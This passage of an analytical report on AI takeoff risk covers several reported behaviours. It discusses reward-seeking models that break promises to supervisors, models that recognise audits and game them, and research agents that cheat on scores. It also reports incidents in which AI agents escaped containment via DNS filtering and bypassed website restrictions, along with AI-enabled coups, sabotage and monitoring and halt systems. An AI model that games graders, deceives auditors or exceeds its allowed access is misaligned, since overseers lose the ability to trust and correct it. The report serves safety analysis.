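The result for full training is reassuring, because developers normally update all the weights in their main training runs. The dependence on instructions is less reassuring, since a company can easily use the same instructions in training and in its product. When Nief and colleagues used the same ChatGPT-style instruction in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also cites newer work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects, as a laboratory's training data usually does.

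In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's commercial model Gemini after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. They traced the blackmail and the date confusion largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers.

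They also found that, for some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts from the training data left both traits in place, but having a different teacher answer them removed both. Perhaps the rest of the old teacher's answers still carried the traits, while the new teacher's answers taught the model to behave differently. Engels and Nanda don't know which examples are responsible, so a laboratory can't simply delete them.

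A laboratory could use several unrelated teachers, but the answers would be worse if its own newest model was the best available. It might also use a new method to test the data for flaws. Hadley and Gultepe biased a teacher by adjusting its internal activity in a chosen direction, and found that the resulting data would push a student's weights in a related direction. This could help auditors detect a trait they already suspect, but it would be less useful for a trait nobody has thought of.

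Accidental transfer can spread a dangerous trait, but some earlier model has to have it first.

### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

Training can also create a flaw that no earlier model had. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or it may learn to work out what the grader scores highly and do that. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

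*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. A model might seek reward without hacking if it notices that it could cheat on a programming test, but solves the problem honestly because it expects that the graders would probably catch it. A developer who looked only at the code would see good work and have no reason to expect the model to cheat once the graders were gone.

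Højmark and colleagues, a team from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two motives apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a single run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The team then gave both copies programming tasks they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

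| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. It was already breaking its promises at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the invented documents. The experiment showed that it would become honest if it believed that honesty scored well, even while believing that its developers wanted the opposite.

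The team found a similar trend in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the versions increasingly sided with the grader over users or OpenAI's leadership as training went on. The models' preferences between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little. The method also gave the right answer for models that the team had deliberately trained to please a particular authority.

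These results come from one family of models without the safety training a company would normally add before release. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. This was a small project from a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, so the result doesn't refute the original finding. But it does mean reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

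Training might spread reward-seeking by selecting for it. If reward-seeking appears in 1% of a model's attempts, and each round of training raises its odds by 10% because it scores slightly better than the alternatives, it will appear in more than 99% of attempts after 100 rounds. If the training covers ten kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind gains in only ten of those rounds, and rises from 1% to about 2.6% of attempts at that kind of task. Working out what the grader will reward can help with every kind of task, so reward-seeking gains in all 100 rounds.

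Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a formal framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on real training runs. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Developers often train on more varied tasks to stop a model from learning narrow tricks, which may therefore encourage reward-seeking.

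An older AI makes the problem worse if it grades the attempts badly. For example, if it accepts wrong answers that sound convincing, the successor learns to sound convincing. Training directly against bad behaviour may not help. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may only teach a reward-seeker which situations the graders care about.

The same selection can spread good traits. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic training scenarios improved models' behaviour on several alignment tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including in subjects outside the training, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. A laboratory can therefore try to select for honesty,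 but it still needs a way to tell honesty from a good imitation.

### How people lose the ability to check

People who do less of the research lose expertise, and they also have fewer chances to find faults. Researchers who prepare their own data and fix their own experiments notice strange things they weren't looking for, such as a model giving similar answers to unrelated questions. If an agent does this work and gives them a summary, they see only what the agent selected.

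Expertise takes longer to disappear, because senior researchers can still judge an AI's experiment after running many of their own. New staff who have mostly supervised agents may never learn to recognize a subtle failure. If a laboratory later wanted to return to human-led research, it might not have enough people who knew how.

AI agents can quickly produce more work than people can check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five Claude agents to reduce faults such as deception in small models. A team worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, and the best result was chosen from roughly 150 methods. If a researcher needed one working day to rerun and understand each method, checking them all would take about seven months.

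Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper about its method before it saw any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed in any important way. This makes the research much easier for people to follow, but they then depend on the monitor to confirm that the papers are accurate. The monitor that checked the code for forbidden shortcuts was the same model as the agents, Claude Opus 4.8.

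Cost also pushes people out of the work. In the study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, while researchers were paid $150 an hour. Starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea didn't improve their results. A manager could easily conclude that people add little. But the study measured only how good the methods were, not whether people who stayed closely involved would be better at noticing a fault.

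### Five audits and a shared blind spot

If people can't inspect a successor thoroughly, a laboratory can commission several audits. Suppose a successor has a serious flaw and each of five audits has a 50% chance of finding it. If the audits are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If all the auditors share a blind spot, they find or miss the flaw together, and the chance that all five miss it stays near 50%.

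Most real cases would fall between these. The table assumes that a certain share of flaws is invisible to every auditor, and that the auditors search for the rest independently. Each audit still finds half of all flaws.

| Flaws invisible to every auditor | Flaws that survive one audit | Five audits | Ten audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
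| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Extra audits soon stop helping if even a tenth of flaws are invisible to all of them. Adding one auditor that uses a different method then helps more than adding five of the same kind, even if the new one finds fewer flaws overall.

A shared blind spot can also make a developer overconfident. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the successor is flawed, each audit has a 50% chance of missing a flaw, and no audit raises a false alarm. After five clean audits, the chance that the successor is flawed falls to about 0.3% if the audits are independent, but only to about 5% if they all miss the same flaws. A developer who wrongly assumes independence underestimates the risk about fifteenfold.

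An inherited flaw can last for generations if it lies in a blind spot that the auditors never lose, because every audit will miss it. If each new model faced five independent audits, the flaw would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving four generations.

AI auditors can share a blind spot, just as AI monitors can. The successor can also cause one by behaving differently when it recognises an audit. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised their test and chose what they thought the testers wanted to see. A developer may learn little more from five audits of such a model than from one. Reading the model's reasoning might expose this behaviour, but frontier models are becoming harder to monitor that way.

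Even the assumed 50% may be too high for a model that hides its flaw well. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a test called AuditBench, in which the automated systems that developers use for audits largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

Auditors can learn to please their graders too. Rosu and Wang tried to train a better auditor by having it investigate models with planted hidden behaviours. Under two simple scoring rules, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations, and kept false alarms rare by including models with nothing to find. A small Claude model trained this way matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 as an auditor.

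### Whether safety research can keep pace

AI can also speed up the research that would catch or prevent these flaws. In the best-known example, an April 2026 project, Claude agents far outdid two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose this task because people will face a similar problem when they supervise AI more intelligent than themselves.

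Chen and colleagues then applied the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power-seeking and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced all ten, and still worked on a test the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect scores on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because each human researcher had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing the results. Even so, agents that can cheaply test 150 methods are useful.

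These successes all depend on having a score to improve, and the agents also found ways to cheat. In the April project, they noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct, so they could judge answers without the weak supervisor. On programming problems, the agents worked out how to group solutions by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were usually right. Wen and colleagues had tried hard to remove such shortcuts from the data. They noticed these, but similar cheating would be harder to spot in research with no clear score.

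*Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two ways to judge research of that kind. People can evaluate the work itself, perhaps with AI help, or the process that produced it, for example by studying how the AI behaves in similar situations. It is an open question how far AI help can extend people's judgement. According to the essay, such help probably would not enable ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory, for instance. Evaluating the process brings back the audit problem, because the developer has to know whether the AI researcher is trustworthy.

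Safety research could therefore fall behind capabilities research even if AI helps it a great deal. Suppose AI speeds up both capabilities research and its own share of safety research tenfold. If half of safety research still depends on human judgement and goes at the old speed, safety research overall goes only about 1.8 times as fast. If people do only a tenth of the work, it goes about 5.3 times as fast, which is still well behind.

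To keep pace, a laboratory would have to reduce the human share of safety work while still being able to tell good results from bad ones. It could do this by designing tests that reliably score work on more safety problems. Wen and colleagues think designing such tests is becoming the main bottleneck. The laboratory could also slow capabilities research until the human part of the safety work caught up.

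The methods would also have to work on the next model before it is released. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, it improved the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they applied the idea badly, not that they had reached a fundamental limit. But a laboratory that releases a new model every three months can't spend six months finding out whether the idea would work if applied better.

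## Conflict and seizure of power among the people who hold the system

A successor that has no hidden flaws, obeys its owners and never leaves the laboratory could still lead to a catastrophe through what people do. A rival government might attack the project because it expects to fall behind permanently. The people who run the system might use it to seize power, or outsiders might steal it. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI with a decisive strategic advantage as "the ultimate weapon" for its owner, whatever the owner's goals. The danger to everyone else depends largely on how long one owner is the only one with such a weapon.

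### How far ahead the leader would be

Turchin and Denkenberger expected the leading AI team to be only a short time ahead. Their guess of 100 teams, spread evenly over two years, puts each team about seven days ahead of the next (730 ÷ 100). A self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself, so they thought a week might not be enough to gain a decisive advantage. They expected several takeoffs at once, with chaotic results.

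With only a handful of leading companies, the gaps would be longer. If five teams succeed at random dates within two years, the average gap between one success and the next is about 122 days (730 ÷ 6, because five dates divide the period into six intervals). If AI research is running at ten times today's pace, the leader would make more than three years' worth of current progress in that time.

| Teams | Period in which they succeed | Average gap | Progress in that gap at ten times today's pace |
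|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Two years | 7 days | 10 weeks |
| 5 | Two years | 4 months | 3.3 years |
| 5 | Six months | 1 month | 10 months |
| 2 | Two years | 8 months | 6.7 years |

The actual gap could be very different from the average. If five dates fall at random within two years, the winner leads the runner-up by less than a month in about 19% of cases and by more than six months in about 24%. The two-year period is also a guess.

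The figure of three years assumes that the leader has already reached the tenfold pace when its 122 days begin. The same lead is worth less if the takeoff builds up gradually, as in the 17-month example with an r of 1.39. Suppose a rival follows the same path four months behind. In its first four months, the leader makes only about four months' worth of progress at today's pace. By month 17, the leader's software quality is about 512 times the starting value and the rival's is about 22 times, a gap equal to about 20 months of progress at today's pace.

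Teams also influence one another, so their launch dates aren't really random. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a first mover can provoke rivals into launching systems before they're quite ready. They cite the telephone patent and the race to bring back samples from the Moon as evidence that competitors may be only hours apart. Secrecy widens the gap, because rivals can't copy or respond to an advance they don't know about. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. A leader could therefore be much further ahead than rivals can tell from its public models, and rivals could also imagine a lead that doesn't exist.

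### From a technical lead to military power

Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example of where a modest lead can become decisive. The weapons there are software, so a state doesn't need factories to make them.

Physical weapons take longer to develop. Chan and colleagues point out that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technological development much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for special materials all take time. Suppose a weapon needs one year of design and two years of construction and testing. If AI makes the design work ten times as fast but can't speed up the rest, the project takes 2.1 years instead of three. If a rival runs the same programme four months behind, the leader would have four months to exploit its advantage before the rival also has the weapon.

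*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes weapons that would let a state subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence from weapons that would give it a "strategic monopoly" on power. A cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure would be the first kind. To gain a strategic monopoly, a state would have to be able to prevent nuclear retaliation, for instance by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile.

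That is a very high standard. A leader with a 90% chance of finding each of a rival's ten submarines at sea would have only about a 35% chance of finding all ten. The leader would probably also have to build and test new sensors or interceptors, perhaps in full view of its rivals. An AI that could locate mobile missile launchers in existing satellite images would need much less construction, so a lead of a few months might matter more in that case.

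### Attacking before being overtaken

A rival might attack the leader before finding out what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, so these cases show that serious people consider preventive war when they fear a rival's rise, but not that they usually start one.

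Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a superintelligence project threatens rival states whether its owner keeps control of the AI or loses it. They expect rivals to sabotage such a project, and think this prospect would deter states from trying to dominate the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals could start by spying, then secretly tamper with training, then openly attack data centres with cyberweapons or missiles, and finally turn to wider war. The owner would struggle to protect the project, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and insiders could still damage it.

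A simple inequality shows when an attack might look worthwhile to a rival:

q × s × L > e × W

- q is the chance that the leader, if left alone, would come to dominate the rival.
- s is the chance that the attack would prevent this.
- L is what the rival would lose under domination.
- e is the chance that the attack would lead to a major war.
- W is what the rival would lose in that war.

Suppose L is 100 and W is 300. If a missile strike has an 80% chance of working and a 30% chance of starting a major war, the expected loss from war is 90. Even if the rival is certain that the leader would dominate it, the strike's expected benefit is only 80, so it isn't worthwhile. If covert sabotage has a 40% chance of working and a 2% chance of starting a war, the expected loss from war is 6, so sabotage is worthwhile whenever q, the chance that the leader would dominate the rival, is above 15%. These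 numbers are invented, but they suggest that sabotage is much more likely than an open attack.

Uncertainty makes a first strike even less attractive. The rival may not know how close the leader is to a breakthrough, whether it keeps copies of the system elsewhere, or how it would respond. The rival has a good reason to wait if waiting would bring better information, but a fast takeoff weakens that reason because the chance to attack may disappear first.

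The calculation also changes if leaders fear domination as much as war, an attitude Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". With both L and W at 100, the missile strike becomes worthwhile once q exceeds about 38%. Leaders who think this way might also take greater risks with their own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, which is about 33,000 times lower than 10%.

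Sabotage could lead to war too, because it usually delays a project without ending it, so a rival may have to repeat it. If a rival sabotages the leader ten times, with an independent 2% chance of war each time, the total chance of war is about 18%. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for sabotage, but it could also lead a government to blame a rival for an accident.

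Deterrence through sabotage works only if governments can see and reach one another's projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security must be strong enough to keep the system away from non-state groups but weak enough to let other countries monitor and sabotage the project. Projects are probably easy to detect as long as training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but a takeoff driven by software could be harder to detect because it could happen in existing data centres, with no new construction for satellites to photograph.

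To keep a dispute from growing into a war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections. AI inspectors might report only whether a site was creating forbidden models, so the owner could keep its other secrets. Voluntary slowdowns could also reassure rivals if those rivals could verify them.

### Seizing power from inside

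The people who control the system could also use it against their own country's institutions. Anyone who attempts a coup today needs help from many soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom may refuse or warn others. Obedient AI could replace many of them, so a trait that usually makes AI safer would help the plotters. If a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI does the work of 90 of them, that chance rises to about 60%.

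In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider how heads of government, military officers or company executives might use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace staff who would refuse illegal orders with AI that is loyal to them personally. Someone who helps train a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to its successors. A small group could also keep the strongest system to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than the people who might stop them.

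Other staff might not notice such private use among everything else the system was doing. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run AI equivalent to at least two million expert researchers. An executive who diverted 1% of that workforce would have the equivalent of 20,000 experts.

Research and persuasion don't by themselves give anyone control of a country. A company's executives would still need soldiers and police to obey them, or at least not to resist. A head of government is in a better position because he already commands armed forces. He would depend less on their consent if AI ran most of the weapons and much of the administration.

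Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law and giving citizens access to AI that can detect unlawful uses. The requirement to follow the law would also have to cover the unrestricted versions that developers keep for research. Regulation could also help someone gain power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow AI research at every company except one it favours.

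### Theft

A thief can get the system without building it. A trained model's weights are computer files, so anyone who copies them gains most of the benefit of the developer's spending on training, and the developer can't recall the copy. A stolen system has escaped its developer's control, but the AI may have played no part in the theft, and the thieves may confine it just as carefully as the developer did.

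Stealing a copy of the system could erase a four-month lead overnight. But the thief also needs enough chips to run it, and the copy goes out of date as the leader improves the original. If AI progress were ten times faster than today, a copy stolen a month ago would be ten months behind by current standards. A government with large data centres could use the copy to start its own takeoff, while a small criminal group could do much less with it.

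Theft of the AI's weights by a rival government might prevent a monopoly and so remove one reason for war. It could also provoke a conflict, since Hendrycks and colleagues put such theft in the same category as covert sabotage. Theft by terrorists is more clearly harmful. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had limited expertise when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI could do far more harm. Threats of sabotage would hardly deter such a group, because it has no large AI project to lose.

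### Diffusion and defence

Rivals can also catch up without stealing anything. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October. The general gap may be larger than these figures. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though private tests may exaggerate it if outside companies run the open models badly.

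If followers stayed this close during a takeoff, no owner would have a capability to itself for long. But four months is about the same as the 122-day gap between five teams, and at ten times today's pace it would equal more than three years of current progress, so the leader could still be far ahead at any given moment.

The lag could also grow. It is measured between released models, and followers can learn less from a company that keeps its best systems for internal use. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April.

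Wider access helps attackers as well. Epoch AI reported in October that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per release. Defenders can use such models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital cannot.

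Chan and colleagues think advances in fields that favour defence could make relations between states more stable. In software, AI can speed up both attack and defence. Biology favours the attacker, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Some defences could make war more likely. A reliable missile shield, for example, would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation, which is why the nuclear superpowers agreed to limit such systems in 1972.

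### Which outcomes would be global catastrophes

Most of these events would fall well short of human extinction or the end of civilisation. A sabotaged data centre might cost billions of dollars, and a coup could take away a whole nation's freedom, but civilisation would survive either. A stable world dictatorship would also fall short, although Bostrom counts it as an existential risk. Turchin and Denkenberger think a global surveillance state could be fragile and collapse completely, which would meet the strict definition. A dictator who no longer needed people to work or fight would have less reason to keep them alive, but that does not mean the dictator would want to kill them.

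Nuclear war is the most direct route from a confined, obedient AI to a global catastrophe. It could begin with a strike on a data centre or with the leader's attempt to disarm a rival. Turchin and Denkenberger note that a war between superpowers would endanger other countries through fallout and nuclear winter. A limited exchange could kill millions without ending civilisation, and it is uncertain whether even a full-scale war would end it.

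A cyberwar would have to damage much of the world for long enough to cause famine and collapse. This is conceivable, because large electrical transformers can take years to replace, but it would require far more than a successful attack on one country. A pandemic caused with a stolen system would have to be worse than the Black Death, which killed about half the people in Europe without ending civilisation there.

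## The time left to notice a failure and stop

A harmful design, a flawed successor or a dispute between governments does less damage if people notice it early enough to act. They have to detect the problem, find its cause, decide what to do and fix it. These steps depend on meetings, investigations and engineering work, which don't automatically speed up when AI research does.

### How much progress fits into a delay

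Suppose a laboratory takes two weeks to notice a fault in its newest model, four to diagnose it, one to choose a response and five to make the repair. If each new model takes three months to build, the repair is ready just before the next one. If each takes three weeks, the laboratory builds four more models before the repair is ready, and the fault may have reached all of them.

The table measures each delay by how long the progress made during it would take at today's pace. The six-month figure comes from *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), which notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for that long before its release. The two-year figure for a law is a guess.

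| Cause of the delay | Length | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before a new model may do research | 14 days | 28 days | 140 days |
| Outside review | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Internal use before release | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Passing a law | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |

At ten times today's pace, a three-month outside review would therefore end with a report on a model as outdated as a mid-2024 model is in December 2026. If every developer stopped research during the review, the model under review would still be the newest when the report came out.

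Acceleration also leaves less time after each warning sign. In the 17-month example with an r of 1.39, progress takes about seven and a half months to go from twice the original pace to ten times, and less than two of those months to go from five times to ten. A government that waited for unmistakable proof would have very little time to act. Long training runs would lengthen these periods. METR found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but that doesn't mean the company has reached the example's two-times point, because the example starts with fully automated research.

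### How speed worsens the other dangers

Faster progress makes confinement tests outdated sooner. The UK AI Security Institute and its partner spent five months building their hardest simulated network. At ten times today's pace, models would improve as much in those five months as they now do in more than four years.

People can accept many more outputs from an AI before the first harmful one does visible harm. If a harmful design takes a year to injure anyone, a laboratory that accepts 1,000 outputs a day from its AI will have accepted about 365,000 by then. At 10,000 a day, it will have accepted 3.65 million, and investigators may have to check many of them for the same fault.

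Faster progress also means that removing a flaw from a successor can set a laboratory back further. If the flaw takes a year to become apparent, the laboratory may have to go back to a model that predates it. At ten times today's pace, that would mean losing as much progress as is now made in ten years. Managers would be under great pressure to patch the current model instead, even if nobody was sure the patch worked.

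Governments would have to judge one another from information that goes out of date faster. A two-month-old intelligence report would be as outdated as a 20-month-old one is today, so leaders might act on what they feared a rival had built since.

### Defences that also speed up

Chan and colleagues think that in largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, dangers and defences could both move at the speed of AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) predicts that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

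OpenAI's monitoring already works partly this way. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and they are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches.

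Automating only part of a response may not be enough to keep up with faster research. In the 12-week example, suppose AI makes diagnosis and repair ten times faster, but noticing the fault and choosing a response still take three weeks. The whole response then takes 3.9 weeks. If research is also ten times faster, 39 weeks' worth of progress happens in that time, compared with 12 before. To bring that back to 12 weeks' worth, the laboratory would have to notice the fault and choose a response in about two days.

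Laboratories can save time by making some decisions in advance. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, staff should pause when in doubt, without having to call a meeting first. Physical defences such as vaccines would speed up less. Chan and colleagues add that the order of advances matters, since models skilled in biology might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

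After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on research tasks that involved executing code or using tools with internet access. It then restored the work in stages. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones.

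The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. A research model found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the alert counted as a likely breach of a critical boundary, OpenAI should have paused about two hours earlier under its August rule.

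OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and decided to retrain the model involved from the start. During the pause, it also held back the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, says the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

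OpenAI has since built a central halt system called Control Room, which it describes in its November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*. The system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains the design. Control Room acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay exists because the infrastructure briefly stores each job's permission to run instead of checking it continuously. If Control Room fails, leading models' research jobs also stop.

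This improvement matters because a large group of agents can do a lot in a few hours. 日本時事新聞 mentions that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, the group would take nine million actions in two and a half hours but only 35,000 in 35 seconds.

But the 35 seconds start when someone gives the order, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to stop. In September, a faster switch would have saved most of the two and a half hours only if staff had been ready to use it. Stopping a model also doesn't undo the production of a design that a factory has already made.

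### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that pretraining will begin in January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic mainly wanted time to better protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment.

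The AI Futures Project estimates that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, presents the estimate and thinks it is slightly too low. Lifland says the effect is small because research and development continues. Anthropic's existing models can keep writing code and running experiments, and its staff can keep looking for better algorithms. If software doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months, six weeks of research lets the same chips do about 24% more useful training. The model that starts training in January will therefore be better than one that started in November.

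*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, found similar weaknesses in Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Developers could also save up better algorithms while a limit lasted and use them all at once when it ended. A developer might also cheat by making a model score badly on purpose. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues still support such limits because a temporary slowdown gives people more time.

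The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If better security prevents a theft in the meantime, the delay could be worth much more than that.

### Waiting before a new model does research

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, and calls the idea "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

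Lifland estimates how much such waits, if they applied throughout takeoff, would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
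|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |

Lifland's figures in the second row are for a wait of 60 to 90 days, with a delay of up to five months for white-collar work. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of more than 60 days because the waits add up over several generations. But Gould and Bostock point out that research continues during each wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The total delay can therefore be shorter than the sum of the waits. If there were six generations before superintelligence, six 60-day waits would total 360 days, and a delay of 126 days would be only about a third of that.

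A fixed wait causes a proportionally larger delay as the feedback loop gets shorter. If each generation needs the new model's help to begin, a 14-day wait lengthens a 90-day generation by 16% and a ten-day generation by 140%. By Ord's theorem, a wait in every loop would also keep progress finite.

The rule's effect depends heavily on which models it covers. In the calculation for the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a laboratory could make many small upgrades without ever triggering the rule.

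The mathematician Olle Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop. Lifland also wants a longer wait, but thinks the experiment is useful practice.

### What outsiders can see

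People outside a company can't respond to a failure they don't know about. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a three-month delay would cover about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

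On 16 September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will disclose such cases. The framework is voluntary. Any employee can propose a case for publication, and an internal safety group decides when staff disagree.

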